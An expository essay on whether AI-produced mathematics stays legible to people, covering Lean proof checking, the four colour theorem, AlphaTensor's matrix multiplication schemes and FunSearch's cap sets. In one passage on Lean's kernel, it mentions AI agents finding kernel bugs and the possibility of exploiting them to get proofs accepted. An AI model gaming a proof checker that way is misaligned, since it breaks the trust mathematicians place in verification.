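# Whether AI-generated mathematics remains recognizably human mathematics, and what that shows about ethics

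## What it means for machine-made mathematics to be recognizable

Machine-made mathematics is mathematics in which a computer program finds the construction, the counterexample or the proof. Programs first did this for a famous problem in the 1970s, by working through more cases than a person could. Since 2022, machine-learning systems have found results that mathematicians had missed, and in 2026 they settled several celebrated open problems. We can be certain that such a result is true without anyone knowing why. In November 2026, the maintainers of Lean, a proof-checking program, certified a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day of its release, before anyone had written the argument out for human readers (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

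Whether people can still recognize machine-made mathematics as their own kind of mathematics depends on what "recognize" means. The word has at least five meanings here, and Fermat's Last Theorem illustrates them all. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is three or more.

1. People understand the statement. Anyone who knows what a power is can follow Fermat's.
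2. Someone, or something, can check the result. Referees went through the proof that Andrew Wiles completed with Richard Taylor and published in 1995, and in 2026 a computer verified a version with every step spelled out.
3. People can grasp the ideas. From a solution to Fermat's equation one could build an elliptic curve (a kind of cubic equation) too strange to match any modular form (a kind of highly symmetric function). Wiles proved that every curve of the relevant type does match one, so there is no solution.
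4. The concepts are ours. Number theorists had studied elliptic curves and modular forms for generations before Wiles used them. Fermat himself would have recognized neither, which is a reminder that the stock of human concepts grows.
5. The question is one that people would have asked. Fermat wrote this one in a margin around 1637.

A proof can make a theorem more secure without adding to anyone's understanding, as the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did in 2026. It was written by Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines in eleven days and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems on the way. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a human effort to do the same job, compiled the code himself and said that we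 learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

Here, a result is *legible* if a trained person can follow the reasons for it as well as check it. It is *continuous with human mathematics* if mathematicians already had its concepts, methods and questions or can readily add them to their own.

### Formal and intelligible proof

In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical and an intelligible notion of proof. In the logical sense, a proof is a chain of deductions that a mechanical procedure can check without understanding the argument. Written out completely, it is a formal proof. In the intelligible sense, a proof consists of ideas that mathematicians can understand, explain to other experts, connect with what they know and use again. For most of history there was little need to tell the two apart, because nobody could produce an enormously complicated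 deduction without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true. A machine can produce such a deduction without first grasping those ideas.

The opposite failure, in which mathematicians understand an argument that isn't yet a proof, is older. When Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, experts soon believed it because of its high-level ideas. A referee's questions then exposed a gap that took a year to repair, as Fukui (2026) recounts in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, a history of how mathematicians have accepted proofs.

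The best-known case for putting understanding first is *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), in which the geometer William Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems. He noted that people new to computers might print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they did not want the list. He also gave a reason why a formal proof can lose something. A mathematician may think of a derivative as the slope of a tangent, as a speed, as the best straight-line approximation to a curve, or as what appears under an ever stronger microscope. These ideas start to look the same when translated into precise definitions, although each suggests different things to try next. Thurston wrote that formal proofs were for the present "out of reach and mostly irrelevant", but they are no longer out of reach.

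Thurston was defending himself as well as describing his profession. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had just cited his geometrization theorem, about the shapes of three-dimensional spaces, as an example of an insight presented without a full proof. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that readers often forget this context. In their *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn replied that understanding comes on many levels, and that a mathematician of Thurston's power should be careful about generalizing from his own experience. Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor, in *As Thurston Says*, compare his essay with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians who use computers and describe a very different practice. So Thurston's essay is good evidence that many mathematicians want understanding from a proof, but weaker evidence that all of them do or that a proof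 without it is worth little.

De Toffoli and Duede make the stronger claim that a certified answer without an intelligible proof has not solved the problem. After the Riemann proof, their *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* added that proofs are special because a reader can, in principle, check one without relying on anyone else. This point has less force against formal proofs than it may seem, since anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the check. But rerunning it doesn't explain why the theorem holds, and lacking that explanation is a practical problem. Fukui, a psychiatrist who writes as an outsider to mathematics, calls the shortfall an "understanding debt" because "methods only travel through minds", so nobody can apply a device to the next problem until somebody sees why it works. An AI might apply it unaided, though, in which case mathematics would keep advancing without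 people keeping up.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Mathematicians use it to write statements and proofs that a computer can check. A theorem two lines long shows how:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line states that for any propositions `p` and `q`, if `h` is a proof that both are true, then `q` and `p` are both true. The second line is the proof. Lean treats a proof as an object, much like a number or a list, and a proof of "p and q" is a pair made of a proof of `p` followed by a proof of `q`. The expression `h.2` picks out the second member, `h.1` picks out the first, and the angle brackets join them in the new order. Lean's kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects each step, then checks this pair against the statement. The pair must begin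 with a proof of `q`, and `h.2` is one. If the second line were `⟨h.1, h.2⟩`, the kernel would reject the theorem because the pair would begin with a proof of `p`.

People write long proofs using higher-level commands, called tactics, which generate the underlying object automatically. The kernel checks whatever the tactics produce, so bugs in them do not threaten soundness, as Lean's reference manual explains. The guide *What is the kernel?* calls this the de Bruijn criterion, meaning that one needs to trust only the small program that checks a proof, however elaborate the search for it was. A proof's correctness therefore does not depend on whether a person or a machine found it, or on whether anybody has read it.

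The kernel is software, and in 2026 AI agents became good at finding bugs in it. The developers responded with more kernels, written independently so that a mistake in one is unlikely to recur in the others. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes one of these, con-leche, which has a machine-checked proof that it is consistent if ordinary set theory is. Its creator, Breitner, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) not having seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug unless someone had asked it to.

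Proofs in Lean usually start from Mathlib, a shared library that volunteers maintain. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, counts nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and more than 700 contributors. An author can cite a standard inequality from the library instead of proving it again. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says the library covers most of an undergraduate degree and a good part of graduate school. A machine that builds on Mathlib therefore begins with human concepts, though it can also define new ones.

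The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. Two lines of Lean assert that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n$ at least three. They look like Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though no proof of it will ever pass. A mathematician who knows Lean spots this mistake at once, but when a statement is longer, even someone who knows the theorem well may be unable to vouch for its formal version. When the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of all finite symmetry, the statement alone depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions.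 Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the catalogue's exceptional entries.

Formal work can add to understanding, too. Taylor finds that formalizing a theorem by hand to Mathlib's standard gives perhaps the deepest understanding of it, because the person doing it has to look for the best statement and the most efficient proof. Taylor uses autoformalization, in which an AI translates ordinary mathematical text into Lean, to check quickly that a theorem is correct. Even formalizing by hand can leave gaps in understanding. According to slides from Lean (2026), the team that verified a difficult theorem of Peter Scholze's, which Scholze had admitted having lingering doubts about, simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

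### Unreadable proofs before AI

Proofs that nobody can read have existed for half a century. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which says that if each country on a map is a single connected piece, four colours are enough to colour the map so that countries with a common stretch of border differ. They showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of a long list of local arrangements of countries. A computer then checked each arrangement and confirmed that no such map could contain it.

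The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no one could survey this proof, that is, go through it and take in the whole. He argued that accepting it let an empirical element into mathematics, because belief in the theorem now rested partly on a machine having run correctly, much as belief in a physical law rests on experiments. Thurston thought that few people doubted the theorem or its proof, and that the controversy came from a continuing wish to understand it. Later events favour his reading. Four mathematicians published a simpler computer proof in 1997, and one of them, Thomas, still described the result as "not yet fully understood" in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that the kernel of Coq, another proof assistant, could check, which met the worry about trusting the original program. Yet Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's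 long conversation*, still gives the theorem as the canonical example of proof becoming separated from understanding.

A more extreme case followed in 2016, concerning Pythagorean triples such as 3, 4 and 5, where $3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2$. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that if every whole number is coloured red or blue, some triple must be all one colour. One can colour the numbers up to 7,824 without producing such a triple, but not the numbers up to 7,825.

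The method translates the colouring problem into logic by giving each number a variable that is true for red and false for blue. For each triple, at least one of its three variables must be true and at least one must be false. The program then has to determine whether any assignment meets all these conditions. With 7,825 variables there are about $10^{2355}$ assignments, too many to try one by one, so the program divided the search into cases and derived contradictions that each eliminated huge numbers of assignments at once. The search took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes how a formally verified checker later confirmed a reconstruction of the argument in a million cases, assuming the translation into logic was right.

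By most of the five standards, this is human mathematics. A schoolchild can understand the statement, the concepts are whole numbers and squares, computers have checked the answer, and the mathematician Ronald Graham had offered a prize for it. Only the ideas are missing, since nothing in the proof suggests why the colouring should fail at 7,825 and not somewhere else. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) uses the problem to illustrate that a formal proof may be the only kind available for some questions. If so, the proof may lack a reason because there is none to find, not because a machine produced it.

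### How much human mathematics the systems have seen

People designed the search programs of 1976 and 2016 by hand. The systems of the 2020s learn, so when their work resembles ours, what we can conclude depends on what they learned from.

Systems that train from scratch, without human examples of the task, are at one extreme. The main example is AlphaTensor (2022), which Google DeepMind built to find faster ways of multiplying matrices. It had the rules of the problem and a score, so if it arrives at a method that people also found, it cannot have copied the method from them.

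FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, combine a language model with a search controlled by an automatic test. According to Williamson, the model in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve proposes computer programs similar to ones it has seen, and a score determines which are kept. AlphaProof searches for proofs and uses Lean to check them. Human material influences what these systems try, but they keep results based on the test, which does not measure human taste.

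General-purpose language models such as GPT and Claude have absorbed the most human mathematics. They first learn to predict the next fragment of text across a large part of the internet, including mathematics, and further training then makes them useful for solving problems. We should therefore expect their mathematics to resemble ours, and a departure would be more informative than a resemblance. People have also usually chosen the problems that all these systems work on, so we can infer little about how a machine reasons from the fact that its question is a human one.

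Whether such resemblances are good evidence matters to ethics because of the convergence argument, which holds that sufficiently good reasoners would reach the same moral truths, just as they would reach the same mathematics. People who hope to recognize a superhuman reasoner's ethics need the comparison to show more than agreement about which theorems are true. If its proofs can be certain but opaque, its ethics might also be correct but opaque. And if its proofs are readable only because it learned from human texts, its agreement with us isn't evidence that it discovered anything independently.

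## AlphaTensor: faster schemes for multiplying matrices

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Computers constantly multiply matrices, for example in neural networks and scientific simulations, so a method that needs fewer steps is valuable. In the standard method, each entry of the product combines a row of the first matrix with a column of the second. If $A$ has entries $a_{11}, a_{12}$ in its top row and $a_{21}, a_{22}$ below, and $B$ is numbered the same way, then the top-left entry of their product $C$ is $c_{11} = a_{11}b_{11} + a_{12}b_{21}$. Each of the four entries of $C$ takes two multiplications, for a total of eight. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed that seven are enough.

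### Strassen's seven products

Strassen's scheme begins with these products:

$$
\begin{aligned}
m_1 &= (a_{11} + a_{22})(b_{11} + b_{22}) \\
m_2 &= (a_{21} + a_{22})\,b_{11} \\
m_3 &= a_{11}(b_{12} - b_{22}) \\
m_4 &= a_{22}(b_{21} - b_{11}) \\
m_5 &= (a_{11} + a_{12})\,b_{22} \\
m_6 &= (a_{21} - a_{11})(b_{11} + b_{12}) \\
m_7 &= (a_{12} - a_{22})(b_{21} + b_{22})
\end{aligned}
$$

Adding and subtracting them gives the entries of $C$:

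$$
\begin{aligned}
c_{11} &= m_1 + m_4 - m_5 + m_7 & c_{12} &= m_3 + m_5 \\
c_{21} &= m_2 + m_4 & c_{22} &= m_1 - m_2 + m_3 + m_6
\end{aligned}
$$

The top-right entry is the easiest to check. Multiplying out $m_3 + m_5$ gives $a_{11}b_{12} - a_{11}b_{22} + a_{11}b_{22} + a_{12}b_{22}$. The two middle terms cancel and leave $a_{11}b_{12} + a_{12}b_{22}$, as the standard method requires. The other entries work out in the same way.

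The scheme saves one multiplication but uses 18 additions and subtractions instead of four, so it isn't worth using on single numbers. It becomes useful for larger matrices because it never swaps the order of an $a$ and a $b$, so the entries can themselves be matrices, for which order matters. One can cut a 4×4 matrix into four 2×2 blocks and apply the scheme to the blocks. This takes seven block products of seven multiplications each, or 49 multiplications, where the standard method takes 64. Each further doubling of the matrix size increases the number of multiplications sevenfold instead of eightfold. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, Strassen's scheme needs about 282 million multiplications and the standard method about 1.07 billion. The number of multiplications for $N \times N$ matrices grows like $N^{2.807}$ instead of $N^3$, where 2.807 is $\log_2 7$. In 1971 Shmuel Winograd,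 and independently John Hopcroft and Leslie Kerr, proved that six multiplications are not enough for 2×2 matrices.

### Schemes as sums of simple arrays

One can also describe a scheme as a way of taking apart a three-dimensional array of numbers, or tensor. For 2×2 matrices, the array has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells. The positions along one edge correspond to the entries of $A$, those along another to the entries of $B$, and those along the third to the entries of $C$. Each cell therefore corresponds to one entry from each matrix. It contains a 1 if the product of its $a$ and $b$ is one of the terms summed to give its $c$, and a 0 otherwise. The resulting tensor, $T$, contains eight 1s, one for each multiplication in the standard method.

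A single multiplication corresponds to a simpler array, which mathematicians call a rank-one tensor. It comes from three lists of numbers, $u$, $v$ and $w$, with one number for each entry of $A$, $B$ and $C$. The cell in position $(i, j, k)$ holds $u_i v_j w_k$. The lists $u$ and $v$ specify which sums to multiply, and $w$ specifies where the answer goes. For example, Strassen's $m_2 = (a_{21} + a_{22})\,b_{11}$ goes into $c_{21}$ with a plus sign and into $c_{22}$ with a minus sign, so its lists are $u = (0, 0, 1, 1)$, $v = (1, 0, 0, 0)$ and $w = (0, 0, 1, -1)$. They produce an array with four nonzero cells. Only the cell for $a_{21}$, $b_{11}$ and $c_{21}$ belongs in $T$, and the other products in the scheme cancel the remaining three.

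A scheme with $R$ multiplications is exactly a way of writing

$$T = \sum_{r=1}^{R} u^{(r)} \otimes v^{(r)} \otimes w^{(r)},$$

where $\otimes$ stands for building an array from lists as above. The smallest possible $R$ is the rank of $T$. Computing the rank of an ordinary two-dimensional table is easy. For three-dimensional arrays the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method would also solve a huge range of other problems that seem intractable.

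### The game and its training data

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the search for such sums into a single-player game in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*. The game starts from $T$. On each move, the player chooses lists $u$, $v$ and $w$ and subtracts the array they produce, trying to reach an array of zeros. The player loses a point for each move, so shorter games score better. The arrays subtracted in a successful game add up to $T$, so they always form a correct scheme. The game is hard because most sizes of interest allow more than $10^{12}$ moves at each step, compared with hundreds in chess or Go.

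AlphaTensor plays this game by combining a neural network with a search, as its predecessor AlphaZero did for board games. Given the current array, the network suggests moves and estimates how many more the game will need. The search tries out sequences of the suggested moves, and the network then trains on the finished games.

The network learned from two kinds of data, neither of which included a scheme that a person had found. The team made 5 million artificial examples by drawing lists at random and adding up their arrays, which is easy even though the reverse is hard. Each example paired an array with a known way of taking it apart. The rest of the data came from AlphaTensor's own games, and the team added the highest-scoring ones to the examples for it to imitate.

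People supplied the question. They had worked out the link with tensors decades earlier, and they chose to count multiplications. The team also limited the numbers in the lists to a small set, such as the whole numbers from −2 to 2, and used known symmetries of the problem, for example by having AlphaTensor play in about 100,000 randomly chosen coordinate systems.

### What AlphaTensor found

AlphaTensor matched or beat the lowest number of multiplications then known for every matrix size it tried, up to 5×5. It rediscovered Strassen's scheme, and for 3×3 matrices it matched the 23 multiplications of Julian Laderman's 1976 scheme.

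AlphaTensor's most famous result is for 4×4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Using Strassen's scheme twice takes 49 multiplications, and nobody had improved on that in half a century. AlphaTensor needed 47. Adding and subtracting are the same in this arithmetic, so terms can cancel that otherwise would not, and a scheme that relies on this fails for ordinary numbers. Perminov (2026), in *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product*, cites the 47-multiplication schemes as examples of schemes that often cannot be converted to ordinary arithmetic. But AlphaTensor also improved some records in ordinary arithmetic. It multiplied a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix using 76 multiplications, where the previous record was 80.

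For 4×4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor never found a scheme with fewer than 49 multiplications, but it found more than 14,000 inequivalent schemes with 49. Two schemes are equivalent if a symmetry of the problem turns one into the other, for instance by reordering the products or changing the coordinates. Until then, the only known scheme with 49 multiplications was Strassen's, applied twice.

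### What people can follow

Anyone can verify one of these schemes by multiplying it out. For 4×4 matrices this means checking 4,096 cells, which is trivial for a computer and tedious but possible for a person. The list of products contains no reason why 47 should be enough, and no hint of whether 46 would be. Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls AlphaTensor a "combinatorial search engine" for spaces too vast and unstructured for human intuition.

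Strassen's scheme has the same gap, since one can see that the terms cancel without seeing why such a set of products exists. Mathematicians later found explanations. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) mentions some of them, including one that builds Strassen's scheme from its symmetries and another that derives Laderman's scheme from a variant of Strassen's. So even before machines found any schemes, a scheme could be hard to understand when it appeared and be explained later.

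Fawzi and colleagues generalized one of AlphaTensor's results straight away. They had used it to look for ways of multiplying a list of $n$ numbers by a skew-symmetric matrix, one whose entries change sign when reflected across the diagonal. They noticed a pattern in the solutions for $n$ = 3, 4, 5 and 6, extended it to every $n$ and proved that it works. The method uses $(n-1)(n+2)/2$ multiplications, which for large $n$ is about half as many as earlier methods needed. They had a series of related solutions to compare, which a single scheme with 47 products does not provide.

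### How people and other programs responded

AlphaTensor had also lowered the record for 5×5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 multiplications to 96. Less than a month later, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reached 95 by modifying AlphaTensor's scheme. They announced the result in *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in Z_2^{5×5}* (2022), whose title strings together the initials of AlphaTensor's thirteen authors. The note also gives a 47-multiplication scheme for 4×4 matrices modulo 2, which they found by starting from the standard 64-multiplication method. It is not equivalent to AlphaTensor's scheme.

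Their technique, which became known as flip-graph search, involves no machine learning. It looks for two terms that share a list and rewrites them:

$$u \otimes v \otimes w + u \otimes v' \otimes w' = u \otimes (v + v') \otimes w + u \otimes v' \otimes (w' - w).$$

Multiplying out the right-hand side shows that the two sides are equal. Such a flip keeps the scheme correct and its length unchanged, but it changes which terms have lists in common. If two terms come to share two lists, they merge into one, which saves a multiplication. The program makes random flips until this happens. So random flips, each a step of elementary algebra, could also reach a record that AlphaTensor had set by learning.

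Moosbauer and Michael Poole refined the search by restricting it to schemes with a chosen symmetry, which leaves far fewer to explore but misses every scheme without that symmetry. They found schemes with 93 multiplications for 5×5 matrices and 153 for 6×6. *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F2* (Medley, Gokul and colleagues, September 2026) lowered the record for 7×7 matrices modulo 2 from 248 multiplications to 245, using a program that makes over a billion steps a second. Perminov used only a laptop and a desktop to improve the records for 207 of 680 matrix formats, mostly by combining smaller schemes.

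In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a scheme that multiplies 4×4 matrices using 48 multiplications. It works for complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) treats this as the first improvement on 49 for general number systems since Strassen, although Dumas and colleagues note an earlier announcement of a similar result. Using the scheme repeatedly lowers the exponent from 2.807 to about 2.792.

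Dumas and colleagues found that the complex numbers were unnecessary. They identified 32 symmetries that only shuffle the scheme's 48 terms among themselves. These symmetries divide the terms into a family of 16 and a family of 32, and one "seed" term from each family generates the rest of it. A change of coordinates removes the complex numbers from both seeds and from the symmetries, which gives an equivalent scheme with ordinary fractions. Judging by its title, the follow-up *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) refines the scheme further. AlphaTensor as it stands could not have produced the version with fractions, because its designers had restricted it to whole numbers.

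Two seeds and a few symmetries are much easier to take in than 48 long products, but they do not explain why the scheme has those symmetries. Strassen's and Laderman's schemes have similar symmetries, and Dumas and colleagues write that their "structural origins remain unclear".

The latest progress on 3×3 matrices came when Tomar (2026), in *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23*, proved that Laderman's scheme uses the fewest multiplications possible modulo 2. The same holds for schemes with whole-number coefficients, since replacing each coefficient by its remainder on division by 2 gives a scheme modulo 2 of the same length. The proof rules out a scheme with 22 products by examining the possible factors taken from $A$. Constraints and symmetry narrowed these to 75,327,600 sets of factors, and a computer showed that none of them extends to a full scheme. The proof has been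 verified by Lean's kernel, but it is no more readable than the proof about Pythagorean triples. If fractions are allowed, the minimum is still unknown and lies between 21 and 23, according to Perminov (2026), in *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices*.

The fewest known multiplications in late 2026 are as follows.

| Size | Arithmetic | Standard method | Fewest known | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
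| 2×2 | any | 8 | 7 | Strassen, 1969 |
| 3×3 | any | 27 | 23 | Laderman, 1976 |
| 4×4 | modulo 2 | 64 | 47 | AlphaTensor, 2022 |
| 4×4 | ordinary | 64 | 48 | AlphaEvolve, 2025 |
| 5×5 | modulo 2 | 125 | 93 | Moosbauer and Poole, flip-graph search |
| 6×6 | modulo 2 | 216 | 153 | Moosbauer and Poole, flip-graph search |
| 7×7 | modulo 2 | 343 | 245 | Medley and colleagues, flip-graph search, 2026 |

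Machine-learning systems set only the two 4×4 records. The others belong to people working by hand or to search programs that people designed.

### One solution or many

AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's scheme for multiplying 2×2 matrices without having a copy to learn from. Hans de Groote had proved in 1978 that all seven-multiplication schemes for 2×2 matrices are equivalent, so any search that gets down to seven finds Strassen's scheme, up to symmetry. The agreement between AlphaTensor and Strassen is therefore real, but it tells us little about whether they had anything else in common.

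The same is true of a second rediscovery. Fawzi and colleagues gave AlphaTensor the array for cyclic convolution, a standard way of combining two lists of numbers, in arithmetic modulo 17. It found the discrete Fourier transform, which mathematicians and engineers use widely. Finding such a central human concept is more impressive than finding an isolated trick. Yet here too the shortest solution is unique, apart from the order and scaling of its terms.

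Agreement is much weaker when a problem has many solutions. Perminov counts at least 78,634 inequivalent schemes for multiplying 3×3 matrices with 23 multiplications, so a system that matches Laderman's total may have found a different scheme. People knew of this variety before AlphaTensor. Rodney Johnson and Aileen McLoughlin described whole families of such schemes in 1986, and Marijn Heule, who co-wrote the Pythagorean triples proof, published more than 17,000 with two colleagues in 2021. For 4×4 matrices, though, people had only the scheme they could get by using Strassen's twice, and AlphaTensor found 14,000 alternatives.

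The schemes a search finds depend on how it scores them. AlphaTensor's usual score counted only multiplications, so it did not favor schemes that people would find tidy. When the team also rewarded speed on a particular chip, AlphaTensor produced schemes with more additions than Strassen's, because the chip's software could combine those additions efficiently. Schemes tuned for one chip did less well on another.

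These schemes are all continuous with human mathematics, even where people do not yet understand them. They consist of sums and products of matrix entries, they answer a question that people had asked since 1969, and mathematicians could study them with the existing theory of symmetry. They give only narrow support to the idea that independent reasoners converge. Two searchers will find the same scheme if only one exists, but otherwise they may agree only on the number of multiplications.

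## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: constructions written as programs

AlphaTensor's schemes were bare lists of products. In 2023 some of the same researchers at Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch, short for "searching in the function space", which instead looks for a short computer program that generates the mathematical object, so people can read the rule behind a result. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) tested it mainly on cap sets.

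### Cap sets

A grid in which every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2 has nine points in two dimensions and 6,561 in eight. Three points lie on a line if, in each coordinate, their values are all the same or all different. So (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) form a line, and so do (0,1), (1,2) and (2,0), whose line wraps around the edge of the grid. A cap set is a set of points with no three in a line, such as (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Each of the other five points in the two-dimensional grid would complete a line with two of these, so no point can be added.

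Scientific American introduced the problem with the card game Set, which is the four-dimensional version. The cards vary in shape, colour, shading and number, with three options for each, and players look for lines.

Points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1 form a cap set, because the three points of a line must take three different values in at least one coordinate. This gives $2^n$ points in $n$ dimensions, but larger cap sets exist. Mathematicians know the maximum size only up to six dimensions, where it is 112. For higher dimensions, they study its growth rate, the number $C$ for which the largest cap set has roughly $C^n$ points. Jordan Ellenberg, who also worked on FunSearch, had proved with Dion Gijswijt that $C$ is at most 2.756. The best lower bound before FunSearch was 2.2180.

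### How FunSearch breeds programs

1. The team writes a fixed program that builds a cap set greedily. It takes the points in order of priority and adds each one unless that would complete a line. Only the function that assigns the priorities can change, and at first it gives every point the same priority.
2. FunSearch picks two high-scoring priority functions from a database and shows them to a language model, which writes a third in the same vein.
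3. FunSearch runs the new function inside the fixed program. The score is the size of the resulting cap set.
4. Functions that run properly go into the database, and the cycle repeats about a million times. The database consists of ten separate populations. Every four hours FunSearch replaces the five weakest with copies of good programs from the others, which keeps the search from getting stuck on one approach.

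The language model receives neither the greedy program nor the scoring. In a critical review, *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, Davis (2024) points out that even a model with superhuman mathematical ability would have no opportunity to use it here. The model contributes a sense of which programs are natural variations on others, learned from code that people wrote. When the team replaced the model with random edits, the results were clearly worse, though better than the team had expected.

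### The cap set with 512 points

FunSearch found a cap set with 512 points in eight dimensions. The previous record was 496, according to Davis. Only four of 140 runs reached 512.

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) describes how the team then tried to work out how the set was structured. FunSearch had produced the points in order of priority, and the first 128 contained no zeros. The grid has 256 such points, so the set included half of them. To find out which half, the team looked at the code, which compared the second coordinate with the eighth, the third with the seventh and the fourth with the sixth. They found that the set contained the zero-free points for which at least two of these pairs match.

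The other 384 points have four or five nonzero coordinates. The team described these too, but only by listing the permitted patterns, 24 for points with four nonzero coordinates and eight for points with five. The construction resembles the Hill cap, a 112-point set that people had already found in six dimensions, which also combines half of the zero-free points with a list of patterns. The new set is therefore connected to earlier mathematics, and people can partly understand it. But two years later Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*, still had no satisfying explanation of why this cap set is so large, and thought it possible that none exists.

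### How reading a program revealed a symmetry

Reading the code was more productive in the work on the growth rate. FunSearch searched for admissible sets, collections of vectors that specify how to combine small cap sets into large ones in higher dimensions. One target was a set of 792 vectors, each with twelve coordinates, seven of them nonzero. FunSearch found a complete set, which raised the lower bound on the growth rate from 2.2180 to 2.2184.

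To understand how the winning priority function worked, the team read it and had FunSearch evolve it further with a slightly different score. A priority function can give high ranks to many vectors that the greedy program then has to reject. The team guessed that a function with fewer rejects would describe the set more tightly and be easier to understand, so they subtracted a tiny penalty from the score for each reject. The new function was longer but showed its regularities more clearly.

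With the coordinates numbered from 0 to 11, the function used a coordinate's position only through its remainder when divided by 4. It compared coordinates only if they were four or eight places apart. It therefore treated the coordinates as four separate groups: {0, 4, 8}, {1, 5, 9}, {2, 6, 10} and {3, 7, 11}. Rotating the three values within a group left a vector's priority unchanged.

The admissible set might still have lacked the same symmetry, because the greedy program could have accepted one vector and rejected its rotated copy. The team checked and found that the set was symmetric. They then guessed that large symmetric sets might exist in other dimensions and rewrote the fixed program to search only for those. The new program could treat each group of three coordinates as a single symbol with seven possible values. With 24 coordinates, this reduces the number of candidate vectors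 from about 282 billion to under six million. The restricted search found a set of 237,984 vectors, which raised the lower bound to 2.2202.

Davis calls this exchange the most interesting part of the project and gives Ellenberg "99.99% of the credit" for it. He also notes that it depended on readable code. A neural network that found the same set directly would have given Ellenberg no code to read.

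All three runs that found a complete 792-vector set found a symmetric one, although fewer than 1% of such sets are symmetric. Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggest two reasons. FunSearch favours short programs, and a symmetric set takes less code to describe. The language model also learned from human code, so it tends to write code with similar traits. Davis thinks the evidence is weak that the model itself favours short programs, but FunSearch explicitly favours shorter ones when it chooses examples for the prompt. On either explanation, the resemblance to human mathematics comes partly from FunSearch's design or the model's training data, so it is poor evidence that an independent reasoner would arrive at the same structures.

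### AlphaEvolve and the 67 problems

AlphaEvolve, which found the 48-multiplication scheme for 4×4 matrices, is FunSearch's successor. It can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines instead of one short function. It uses stronger language models, needs thousands of suggestions from them rather than millions, and accepts advice in ordinary language.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, mostly in analysis, combinatorics and geometry. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, it improved slightly on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight.

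These counts measure how good the constructions were, not whether anyone learned why they work. For most problems the team used "search mode", in which each program is itself a search method that gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. The team reports that such programs are hard to interpret, although people can still study the objects they find. In "generalizer mode", AlphaEvolve has to write one program that works for every size of the problem, and the program is scored on its average performance over many sizes. This is harder, but it produced some of the results the team found most exciting.

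One of these concerned Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. The aim was to find the smallest possible sets in grids whose coordinates are remainders modulo a prime $p$. For primes that are one more than a multiple of 4, AlphaEvolve found a family of three-dimensional Kakeya sets with at most $\frac{1}{4}p^3 + \frac{7}{8}p^2 - \frac{1}{8}$ points, built from the squares modulo $p$. Deep Think, a reasoning system from Google, proved the formula, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the team found that AlphaEvolve's construction matched one from an existing paper except within a three-dimensional slice. They had not given AlphaEvolve that paper, though the ideas may have been in its language model's training data.

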